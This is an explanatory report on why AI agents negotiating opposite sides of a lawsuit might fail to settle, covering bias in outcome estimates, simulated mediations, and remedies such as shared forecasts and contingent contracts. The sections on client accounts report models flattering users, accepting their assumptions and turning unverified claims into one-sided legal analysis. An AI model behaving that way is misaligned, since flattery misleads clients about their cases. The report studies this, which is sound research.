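A rough calculation shows how much bias could lower the agreement rate. In the earlier illustration, 8% of disputes had no settlement range when neither side was biased, and 32% had none when each side was biased 10 points in its own favour. If models settle 98% of the disputes in which they can see a range and none of the others, they will settle about 90% of all disputes without the bias and 67% with it. In a test with fixed limits, the same models would settle 98% in both cases. Models that argued opposite sides of a debate both expected to win, so a bias of this size is plausible, but nobody has shown that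 current models would have it in a negotiation.

The calculation assumes that an agent treats a limit it worked out itself as strictly as one in its instructions, which it may not do. Liang and Xu cite a study by Chen and Huang in which models negotiating as suppliers against human retailers bargained stably only when given a minimum profit. Without a stated limit, an agent might drift towards the middle or give in to a persuasive opponent. An inflated estimate would then cause fewer impasses, but the agent would also be more likely to accept a bad offer when its estimate was right.

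Agents in Project Deal had something closer to a real outside option, because they could turn down one buyer and hope to find another. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus asked for $60 and several buyers competed for it, but for $35 when Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer negotiate the price down. Haiku may have underestimated the chance of a better offer, but Anthropic did not report what the agents expected from other buyers, so this can't be confirmed.

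TERMS-Bench could be adapted to test for mutual optimism. Its mathematical framework includes a value for each side's outside option, which Zhang and colleagues set to zero in the main test. Researchers could replace the zero with an uncertain outcome, such as a court's decision, and give both agents the same documents from which to judge it. They would also need to replace the program with a second agent, so that both sides could misjudge the outcome. Simulated legal mediation has some of these features. If each agent privately stated its estimate before the first offer, researchers could check whether pairs with larger gaps between their estimates failed more often. They could then give the same pairs fixed limits based on the true odds and measure any fall in the failure rate, which would show how much of the original rate came from the agents' own estimates.

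## Would AI agents on opposite sides of a lawsuit settle?

No published experiment appears to have had language models take opposite sides of a lawsuit, estimate the verdict and then bargain over a settlement. Researchers have studied these steps separately. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of the field, lists predicting judgments and simulating trials or mediation as different tasks. Under the settlement condition, two copies of one model that read the same file should settle almost every dispute if neither biases its estimate of the verdict towards its own side. They would find no acceptable deal in about half of disputes if each biased its estimate by half the total cost of a trial, measured as a share of the stake.

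### What simulated mediations and trials measured

Simulated mediation comes closest to a settlement negotiation. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model to play the parties and the mediator in 330 real Chinese civil disputes. The parties and the mediator all received the same short account of the dispute. The mediator also received the established facts, proposed a solution and discussed it with the parties for up to five rounds. A mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final proposal.

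Parties with no particular instructions settled 82% of the time. The settlement rate fell to 29% when one party was instructed to compete, meaning to put its own interests first, and to 11% when all parties were. It is impossible to tell how many of these failures were impasses, because the parties had no trial costs in the simulation and were not asked what they expected a court to decide. The simulation's "litigation risk" score was another model's rating of how likely the dispute was to end up in court, regardless of who would win there.

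Chen and colleagues also rewrote the disputes to add particular sources of conflict. The success rate fell to 53% when they added a conflict over information, such as a misunderstanding, and to 36% when they added misconduct. The information conflicts may have made some parties too optimistic about their cases, but this is a guess without the parties' own estimates.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI mediators on disputes drawn from 972 published Chinese cases. Depending on the mediator, 54% to 91% of disputes ended in a resolution within 20 turns. The study tracked changes in the parties' attitudes, but not their expectations about a verdict. It also found that some mediators reached superficial agreements that left claims unaddressed, and the model scoring the conversations could count these as successes. A binding payment would be a more reliable sign of settlement.

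In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), models played the plaintiff, defendant and judge in 100 Chinese civil cases. The parties could not settle and did not forecast the result. Another model compared the judgments with those of the real courts. The simulated judges scored worst on the amount awarded, which is the figure that matters most in a settlement.

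An AI judge's decision can also depend heavily on who argues the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models of differing ability write the arguments for each side in 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme match-ups, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. These appeals raised hard legal questions, so advocacy may matter less in clear cases. If an AI judge decides a dispute, each side has to predict both how strong its case is and how well it will argue, and it can be too optimistic about both.

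### What the debate bets would mean for a settlement

The debates in which both models expected to win give a rough idea of how far apart two agents' expectations might be. Suppose each bet in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment were a model's estimate of its chance of winning a $100,000 lawsuit. The two sides could then settle only if a trial would cost them at least the belief gap times $100,000 in total. If the loser pays both sides' costs, a trial would have to cost even more for a settlement to be possible.

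| Point in the debate | Average bet on own side | Belief gap | Minimum trial costs for a settlement, each side paying its own | Minimum trial costs, loser paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the other side | 72.9% | 46 points | $46,000 | $85,000 |
| At the end | 83.3% | 67 points | $67,000 | $199,000 |
| At the end, after being told the odds were even | 57.1% | 14 points | $14,000 | $17,000 |

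If a trial cost $30,000 in total, an average pair of debaters could not have settled before or after the debate, but a pair who knew the odds were even could have settled at both points. Real litigants have nobody to tell them the true odds, so the last row shows what reliable information might achieve and is not a forecast.

Opening bets also differed greatly between models. When two copies of o3-mini debated each other, their bets averaged 70%, a gap of 40 points. Copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 56%, a gap of 12.5 points, which would leave room to settle if a trial cost 30% of the stake. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43%, so together they were too pessimistic. Each average comes from 12 bets, and Gemini's bets varied widely.

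These numbers could be too high or too low for a lawsuit. The debaters were betting on their own performance, and an agent predicting how a court will read a file may be more cautious. But the client in a lawsuit wants to win and may give the agent a one-sided account.

### Why two copies of one model differ from two people

Two copies of one model learned from the same data, so if one trusts a witness too much, the other probably does too, whereas two lawyers with different experience can misjudge the same case in different ways. Mistakes that both copies share don't change the gap between the two sides' beliefs about the outcome. But if each copy leans towards the side it represents, the gap still widens, however similar the copies are.

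The earlier illustration, with trial costs of 30% of the stake and a standard deviation of 15 points in each side's errors, shows how much this matters. If the correlation between the two errors is r, the standard deviation of the belief gap is

15 × √(2(1 − r))

This is about 21 points when the errors are independent and 6.7 points when the correlation is 0.9. The table gives the share of disputes with no settlement range. The last column is meant to represent two copies of one model, although nobody has measured the real correlation between their errors.

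| Lean of each side towards itself | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 points | 17% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 32% | 25% | 7% |
| 15 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 points | 68% | 75% | 93% |

When the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.9, random disagreement alone almost never prevents a deal, because a gap of 30 points would be about 4.5 standard deviations from the average. Nearly every missing settlement range is then due to the lean, and the failure rate is much more sensitive to the lean's size. Raising the lean from 10 to 20 points takes the failure rate from 7% to 93%, compared with 32% to 68% when errors are independent. A modest change in a model or its instructions could therefore turn pairs that almost always settle into pairs that rarely do.

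The copies in the debates began with an average gap of 28 points, or 14 points per side. On these assumptions, about 40% of their disputes would have no settlement range. By the end, the gap had grown to 50 points, and almost all of their disputes would have no settlement range. Agents that argue a case at length before discussing money might therefore find it much harder to settle.

The true correlation may be well below 0.9, because two copies can reason differently about the same file. An agent could reduce the error from this variation by averaging several estimates. Models from different companies probably have less correlated errors than copies of one model, but they may still share more mistakes than two people do, because companies train on much of the same text.

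### What happens when litigation gets cheaper

AI could also make settlement harder by making lawsuits cheaper. Suppose two copies of a model each overestimate their own side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the total cost of a trial falls from 30% to 15% of the stake, the share of their disputes in which no settlement is acceptable to both sides rises from 7% to 77%. Without this bias, it rises only to about 1%. Settling saves the two sides the cost of a trial, and optimistic parties settle only if that saving outweighs their disagreement about the odds.

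More Americans are already suing without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards, reaching 22.30% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Cases brought without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. The increase was gradual, which fits the spread of a new technology, but the study cannot show that AI caused it.

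Cheaper drafting would bring more weak claims to court even if plaintiffs' beliefs stayed the same, so the increase doesn't show that plaintiffs have become more optimistic either. A 5% chance of winning $50,000 is worth $2,500. A plaintiff who judges those odds perfectly would not spend $5,000 to pursue the claim, but might spend $500.

The results of these cases are equally ambiguous. Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped draft. These complaints cited more legal authorities than other complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Some plaintiffs may have mistaken a polished complaint for a strong case, while others may have known their case was weak and sued because it cost them little.

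A plaintiff without a lawyer also saves less by settling. If a trial would normally cost each side 15% of the stake and the plaintiff's cost falls to almost nothing, the belief gap that rules out a settlement falls from 30 percentage points to about 15. Both sides still have some reason to settle, because the plaintiff spends time on the case and the defendant pays a lawyer.

Only 0.6% of the federal civil cases that ended in 2025 reached trial. For companies, much of the expense of a lawsuit comes from discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence. In Financier Worldwide's *Discovery disrupted* (2026), the consultant Gail Gottehrer argues that this expense often pushes companies to settle cases they might win. Document review accounted for 64% of spending on electronic discovery in 2024, and AI can do a growing share of that review.

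Gottehrer nevertheless doubts that AI will bring a large increase in trials. Companies will still fear bad publicity and unpredictable juries, and new sources of data, including AI agents themselves, may create more material to review. In the settlement model, the harm from bad publicity raises the amount a defendant will pay to avoid trial, so it can preserve a settlement range when legal bills fall. The parties might also spend what they save on more motions and evidence, and a trial would then cost as much as before.

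### Does an agent inherit its client's version of events?

The calculations for copies of one model assume that both read the same file. In practice, an agent may first hear about a dispute from its own client, who may leave out awkward facts or misunderstand the law. Two unbiased agents could then start with very different estimates. Their errors would also be less correlated, because the agents would be relying on different accounts.

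*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models correct a client's account. Legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. On average, the versions conflicted on about 69% of the facts, and a lawyer could discover or infer the conflicting facts by asking the right questions. Each of 26 models then interviewed a simulated client who knew only the client's version, and wrote a legal analysis.

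The best model, GPT-5.5, asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary, and scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Yet the interview supported about 93% of the claims in its analysis, so an analysis can match what the client said and still be wrong about the case. Models also turned unverified claims into analysis that favoured the client, and they did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk.

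*DLawBench* did not ask models for a probability of winning, so it does not show how many percentage points a one-sided interview adds to their estimates. The legal reasoning scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.499 for GPT-5.2 to 0.562 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that newer models may be less influenced by the client's view. A model might also lower its estimate to account for having heard only one side.

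Models tend more generally to accept what a user assumes. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models accepted the assumptions behind the question in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for people. When users of a Reddit forum described behaviour that other people had judged wrong, the models sided with them 42% of the time. If both parties to a quarrel asked such a model for advice, it could tell each that they were in the right.

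This can also change what the client believes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and said they were less likely to apologise, according to Stanford University (2026). They also rated it as objective as other participants rated the version that did not flatter. These were personal conflicts, not lawsuits, but a client who becomes surer of being right may demand more, and then even an agent that negotiates perfectly will be working with the wrong limit.

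Opposing agents can disagree about a case because they lack facts or because they flatter their clients. An honest agent can apply the law correctly to an incomplete story, while an agent with the full story can still change its assessment to suit the client. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* treats that change as the point where sycophancy enters legal advice. Giving both agents the complete file would remove only the disagreement that comes from missing facts.

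### A test that could decide the question

An adapted version of the Texas accident experiments could show whether agents fail to settle because of mutual optimism. It would need new cases, because published accounts of the original include the judge's award and a model may have learned it in training. Researchers could write several dozen similar disputes with new testimony and sums, and have experienced human judges decide each one in advance. An AI judge would be a poor substitute if, as Suttle and Lillis found, its decisions depend on the quality of the advocates.

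Each pair of agents would go through four steps:

1. Both agents read the same file. Some learn their side before reading it and others afterwards, as in the human experiment on role timing.
2. Each privately estimates the chance that the plaintiff wins and the award the judge would make. Both sides answer the same questions, because models can overstate whichever event a question names.
3. They exchange offers. Every failed exchange costs both sides a fixed share of the claim, and this share varies from case to case.
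4. If the last exchange fails, the judge's decision determines what the defendant pays.

The human experiments did not separate a role's effect on how people read the evidence from its effect on their estimates afterward, but experiments with models can. Researchers can copy a conversation just after the model has read the file, assign one copy to the plaintiff and the other to the defendant, and then ask each for its estimates. The copies are identical until the roles are assigned, so any average difference between their estimates must come from the role. If the gap is larger among agents that knew their side from the start, the role must also have affected how they read the evidence.

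Some pairs would be two copies of one model, and others would be models from different companies. Copies given the same file should rarely disagree by chance, so frequent failures to settle would suggest bias toward their own sides or poor bargaining. In another condition, both agents would see the same forecast from a model that had read the file without taking a side. The forecast would not have to be very accurate to bring their estimates together. Lera and colleagues' system, for example, correctly forecast the outcome of 61% of civil cases. But an inaccurate forecast could lead the parties to settle at the wrong price.

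A final group would receive fixed limits based on the judges' decisions, because agents can miss a good deal for reasons unrelated to optimism. In Ali's (2026) *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a model chose one of four plans to put to a vote of three groups, each of which could veto it. Two of the plans benefited all three groups, but the model proposed one of these in 6 of 60 games. When it was shown how many groups gained under each plan, it proposed one of the two in 31 of 60. The groups accepted every such proposal, so the missed agreements came from the model's choice of plan.

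The following results would count for and against mutual optimism as a cause of impasse:

| Measurement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Plaintiffs' agents give the plaintiff a higher chance than defendants' agents do | The averages are the same for both sides |
| Timing of the role | Agents that learn their side first have a larger gap and settle less often | Timing changes neither the gap nor the settlement rate |
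| Cost of delay | Pairs with a wide gap fail more often when delay is cheap | Failures do not depend on whether the gap exceeds the remaining costs |
| Shared forecast | The gap narrows and more pairs settle | The gap narrows but just as many pairs fail |
| Fixed limits | Most of the failures disappear | Most of the failures remain |

No single row would be enough to show that mutual optimism prevents settlements. If plaintiffs' agents gave higher estimates but pairs failed just as often with fixed limits, the agents would be biased, but something else would be preventing the deals. If only pairs from different companies failed, and their estimates did not depend on which side they represented, the cause would be ordinary disagreement between models. The evidence would be strongest if assigning the agents to sides created a gap between their estimates, the gap predicted which pairs failed,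 and closing it with a shared forecast reduced failures.

The experiment would be affordable. Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 on model access for 240 debates, though the strongest current models and longer files would cost more. About 45 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the original role-timing experiment. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 pairs in each group. The pairs would have to cover many cases, because repeated runs of one case mostly show how models respond to that case.

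Liang and Xu's measures of delay and lost surplus would also be useful, since optimistic agents might settle late instead of never settling. Some might settle early despite a wide gap between their stated estimates, either because those estimates did not guide their decisions or because the agents gave up money they believed their clients could win.

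## What narrows the gap between the two sides' estimates?

In the best-known test of a remedy, people who listed the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining almost always settled, but a similar exercise did not make practising lawyers less overconfident. A forecast can bring the two sides' estimates closer if both see it and trust it. A payment that depends on a later event lets them settle without agreeing on how likely that event is. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people or from theory, but some remedies should be easier to apply to AI agents, because a model can value a case before anyone tells it which side it is on.

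### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In the 1997 version of the Texas accident experiment by Babcock and colleagues, the negotiators in 23 of the 49 pairs listed the weaknesses of their own cases after reading the file and before predicting the judge's award. Their opponents never saw the lists, so being honest did not put anyone at a disadvantage.

| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
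|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The difference in settlement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few pairs. Given the standard error, the true average of the remaining gap between the predictions could plausibly be anywhere from about −$8,000 to $17,000.

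A wider gap between predictions went with longer talks among pairs who had not listed weaknesses, but not among pairs who had. One possible reason is that listing weaknesses also made people less sure of their predictions, and so more willing to compromise even when they still disagreed.

The students who made lists were also warned that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that large differences often led to court, according to the instructions reproduced by Stark and Milyavsky. A plaintiff could have responded to this warning by lowering the prediction. Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate, so the list probably mattered more than the warning. The experiment cannot show whether the list would have worked as well alone.

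Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive before giving the exercise to their law students. Among those who listed weaknesses, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an award $3,065 lower than the defendant's lawyers did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were still $15,684 apart, almost as far apart as without the exercise. The study did not measure whether anyone settled.

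The exercise has worked less well outside the classroom. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied 481 American lawyers with cases set for trial but, according to Stark and Milyavsky, could not reproduce the benefit. They suggested that lawyers with more invested in a real case may resist such exercises. Another possibility is that lawyers who have worked on a case for months already know its weaknesses, so writing them down adds little.

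### Why simpler corrections do less

Asking people to be fair has not worked well. Spamann's reminder to be neutral had no detectable effect on law students. Garth Sundem, who interviewed George Loewenstein for the book *Brain Trust*, reports in a Scientific American blog post that having people write an essay about the other side's point of view did not work either. He says that having them list the weaknesses in their own case helped "a bit". Making such a list forces people to look for evidence they might otherwise ignore, while they can dismiss a warning as meant for someone else.

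More recent results are somewhat more favorable to warnings. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, had 166 people advise one side of a dispute. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried a warning about the bias, an exercise in taking the other side's perspective, and *dialectical bootstrapping*, in which people assume their first estimate was wrong, make a second, and combine the two. These interventions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

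Timing limits all these exercises. Landeo and colleagues describe listing weaknesses as one of the few effective procedures, but parties can use it only after a dispute begins. In their model, a company that is too optimistic about future lawsuits spends too little on preventing accidents, and an exercise during settlement talks comes too late to change that.

A party may also have little reason to correct its own estimate while its opponent stays optimistic. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If each side overestimates its own chance by 15 percentage points, they cannot settle. If only the plaintiff becomes realistic, it will accept $40,000, while the defendant still puts the plaintiff's chance at 35% and will pay up to $45,000. Splitting the difference gives a settlement of $42,500. Compared with the average trial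 result, the plaintiff gains $2,500 and the defendant gains $17,500. If both sides become realistic and split the difference, they settle at $50,000 and each gains $10,000.

A court or mediator could avoid this problem by requiring both sides to do the exercise. Babcock and colleagues point out that American federal judges can already order litigants to attend a settlement conference. They suggest adding the exercise there, with each side keeping its list private.

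### A forecast that both sides can see

In Gans's 2024 model, an AI service can predict the verdict perfectly, and either party can buy the prediction before the talks and prove what it was. A plaintiff who buys it will reveal a predicted win and keep quiet about a predicted loss. But a defendant who knows about the purchase can infer a predicted loss from the silence, because the plaintiff would have revealed a predicted win. The same reasoning applies when the defendant is the buyer, so a single purchase informs both sides.

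If the parties start with the same estimate of the odds, neither buys a prediction. For example, if both give the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and would face equal trial costs, they settle for $50,000. If they bought a prediction first, the defendant would pay either $100,000 or nothing, which still averages $50,000. When their trial costs differ, the party with the higher costs can gain from a prediction, but only at the other's expense. Together they would still lose the fee for the prediction, so they settle first and save it.

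When the two sides start with different beliefs, both want a prediction because each expects it to favour its own case. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 70% while the defendant puts it at 40%. The plaintiff has no lawyer, so a trial would cost it $1,000, while the defendant would spend $19,000. The plaintiff wants at least $69,000 and the defendant will pay at most $59,000, so without a prediction they go to trial.

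With a prediction of the outcome, the two sides can always avoid a trial. If the plaintiff is predicted to lose, it drops the claim. If it is predicted to win, it will accept $99,000 or more and the defendant will pay up to $119,000, so they settle halfway, at $109,000. The table shows what each side expects based on its own estimate of the odds.

| | Expected from a trial | Expected with a prediction | Most it would pay for the prediction |
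|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Receives $69,000 | Receives $76,300 | $7,300 |
| Defendant | Pays $59,000 | Pays $43,600 | $15,400 |

At a price between $7,300 and $15,400, only the defendant buys the prediction, and the case then settles. The parties do not settle before the purchase because the plaintiff expects $76,300 from waiting and the defendant expects to pay far less. If their trial costs were equal, both would value the prediction equally and each would prefer the other to pay for it. Gans leaves the situation of equal trial costs, and the possibility of a joint purchase, to future research.

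### When the forecast is imperfect or one-sided

Real forecasts are imperfect. Gans expects the main results to hold for them too, but with lower demand and more complicated reasoning, because the parties' beliefs would no longer become common knowledge.

Two sides that see the same imperfect forecast and reason perfectly about it can still disagree, because they started with different beliefs. The next table shows the results of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, for parties that start at 70% and 40% and see a forecast that is equally accurate whichever side would win.

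| Accuracy of the forecast | Belief gap if it favours the plaintiff | Belief gap if it favours the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 30 points | 30 points |
| 60% | 28 points | 30 points |
| 80% | 18 points | 23 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 8 points |

If a trial would cost 20% of the stake in total, a forecast with 80% accuracy makes settlement possible only when it favours the plaintiff, and a forecast with 60% accuracy barely helps. Agents that adopted whatever figure they received would agree more easily, but a poor forecast could lead them to settle for the wrong amount.

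Silence also becomes harder to interpret. A party may say nothing because its forecast was unfavourable or inconclusive, or because it never bought one. It could also buy several forecasts and reveal only the most favourable.

Commercial tools already make it easy for each side to bring its own forecast. CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026), a record of a company's presentation at Stanford's centre for legal technology, describes a product for personal injury lawyers. The product reads the case documents and estimates the award in about ten seconds, based on more than 20,000 earlier cases. It can then draft a demand letter with the estimate and the most similar cases.

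In a hypothetical Miami case, the estimated award was $133,000. The January 2026 version did not predict whether the defendant would be found liable, so this figure assumed that the plaintiff would win. If the plaintiff had an even chance of winning, the expected award would be $66,500. A client who mistook $133,000 for the value of the claim could become too optimistic even if the estimate was accurate.

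The two sides may also rely on different records. CodeX reports that some plaintiffs' firms asked the company to pool their case histories because they felt disadvantaged against insurers with far more data. Better information could make each side's forecast more accurate and narrow the gap. But if the two sides' records are skewed in different directions, both may become more confident without their estimates moving closer.

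The parties could prevent selective disclosure by commissioning one forecast together. They would choose the forecaster, the documents and the exact question in advance, and receive the answer at the same time. Sharing the fee would also remove the temptation to wait for the other side to buy a forecast.

### Letting a neutral party decide

In the Scientific American post, Sundem reports Loewenstein's view that a strong optimistic bias on both sides makes arbitration easier to arrange, because people who are sure they are right expect a fair third party to agree with them. Each side may get less than it hoped for, but both avoid a long dispute.

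AI could make such decisions cheaper. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews the result. This kind of arbitration replaces the trial, unlike a non-binding evaluation, which works like a forecast that either side can reject.

Like cheaper lawsuits, cheap arbitration may make settlement less common. If resolving a $100,000 claim costs $2,000 in total instead of $20,000, a belief gap of just over 2 percentage points is enough to rule out a settlement. The parties are then better off than if they had gone through a $20,000 dispute, but worse off than if they had settled for free. Babcock and colleagues cite studies finding that compulsory arbitration of car accident claims in New Jersey mainly drew in cases that would probably have settled anyway, and had no appreciable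 effect on settlement rates or legal costs.

### Agreements that use the disagreement

Two parties who disagree about a future event can make a *contingent contract*, in which a payment depends on what happens. Suppose a defendant accepts blame for an accident, and the claim is worth $100,000 if the plaintiff needs back surgery within two years and $20,000 if not. The plaintiff puts the chance of surgery at 80% and the defendant puts it at 20%. A trial now would cost each side $10,000, and each expects the court to agree with its estimate.

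The plaintiff expects an award of $84,000, so it will accept no less than $74,000. The defendant expects to pay $36,000, so it will offer no more than $46,000. No fixed sum is acceptable to both. But suppose the defendant pays $30,000 now and another $60,000 if the plaintiff needs surgery. The plaintiff values this deal at $78,000, and the defendant expects it to cost $42,000. By its own estimate, each side is $4,000 better off than at trial.

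The contract works because, for each dollar that depends on surgery, the plaintiff expects to receive 80 cents and the defendant expects to pay only 20 cents. The two sides still disagree, and one of them will probably regret the terms, but the contract saves the $20,000 cost of a trial whoever is right.

The event must be one that both sides can check and neither can easily control. A plaintiff who would receive $60,000 for having surgery has a reason to choose it, so an independent doctor might have to decide whether the surgery is necessary. The defendant must also be able to pay two years later. A plaintiff who dislikes risk may prefer a smaller sum now.

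A trial verdict is a poor basis for such a contract. The parties would have to hold the trial to find out who owes what, spending the money a settlement is meant to save. Each could also spend more on lawyers to improve its chance of winning the payment. A cheaper test of the disputed fact avoids both problems. In the English dispute over the Audi, for example, the owner and the dealer could have made payment depend on a test by an engineer they chose together.

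In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved a more general result about two people who share a machine that acts for both. In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse.

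If the robot always divides the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when the cake looks green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal division.

Critch's theorem describes every policy that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. After each observation, the machine should choose the action that maximises

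w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the priorities Alice and Bob agreed on at the start. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they gave to what the machine has since observed, and E₁ and E₂ are the benefits they expect from the action. The machine therefore gives more weight over time to whoever's beliefs better predicted its observations. If the two had the same beliefs, their priorities would never change. With equal starting priorities and a red cake, giving Alice everything scores 27 (0.9 × 30), while dividing the cake scores 20.

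The cake example also shows the danger of betting on mistaken beliefs. An equal division is worth 40 in total, but the bet always produces 30. If the true odds are even, Alice and Bob each average 15 instead of 20. Both accept the bet because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. The surgery contract differs because it saves real trial costs.

Critch assumes that each person knows the other's beliefs and that neither wants to revise their own further. The theorem also ignores outside options, so a policy that gives one person everything can count as Pareto optimal. Critch acknowledges both limits and adds that people may have reason to misstate their beliefs. In the surgery example, a defendant who thought surgery was likely could pretend otherwise to hide how much it would pay to avoid trial.

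### Design choices for agents

A language model can easily read the evidence before learning which side it represents, a remedy that is impractical for people. Babcock and colleagues note that people in a traffic accident, for example, know their side from the outset. A company could give the file to a copy of the model with no client, record its estimate, and only then instruct another copy to negotiate.

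Keeping the forecaster separate from the advocate also lets an agent bargain hard without relying on its own arguments. The forecaster would set a reservation value, and the advocate would treat it as a fixed limit. This might reduce the plaintiff's problem in the earlier example, because an agent can ask for more than $42,500 and still accept that amount if necessary. Recent models kept to their limits almost perfectly in TERMS-Bench, although the researchers set those limits.

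The forecaster should read the original documents and revise the limit when new evidence arrives, or the agent could keep refusing offers because of an outdated estimate. Separating the forecaster from the agent does not help if the client has supplied a misleading file.

A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, can give both sides a common starting point, but only if those cases are comparable to theirs. The share of plaintiffs who win at trial covers only disputes that failed to settle, which are often more evenly matched than other disputes. A plaintiff with a weak claim who started from a 50% trial win rate could become more optimistic.

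The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only an inference for negotiating agents.

| Design choice | Tested | Inferred for negotiating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before assigning a side | People who learned their side last settled more often, though a replication found a much smaller effect | The same order would reduce an agent's bias |
| Separate the forecaster from the advocate | Models keep to limits that researchers give them | They would treat a forecaster's limit the same way |
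| State a base rate or the odds | Models usually adopted the figure in short scenarios and at the start of debates | A shared figure would bring opposing agents' limits closer |
| List weaknesses or reasons the opponent could win | Students settled more often, and debating models' confidence rose less | Agents would also settle more often |
| Ask for the chance of winning and of losing, then reconcile the answers | Models' answers to such paired questions often add up to more than 100% | Reconciling them would remove the excess |
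| Commission one forecast together | Gans's model supports a shared perfect prediction | Agents would accept an imperfect one and settle |

Averaging an agent's paired answers reconciles them. If a plaintiff's agent puts the chance of winning at 60% and the chance of losing at 50%, the second answer implies a 50% chance of winning, so the average is 55%. If the defendant's agent gives the same two answers about its own side, its average is also 55%. The two averages add up to 110%, which leaves a belief gap of 10 points. The method removes the inconsistency in each agent's answers, but not a preference for its own side.

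Using one forecaster for both sides would remove more of the gap, but the forecaster could repeat the same mistake in every case. If it undervalued a certain type of injury, the parties might settle easily while plaintiffs with that injury received too little. Comparing its forecasts with later court decisions could reveal the error, but only if some cases involving that injury still went to court.
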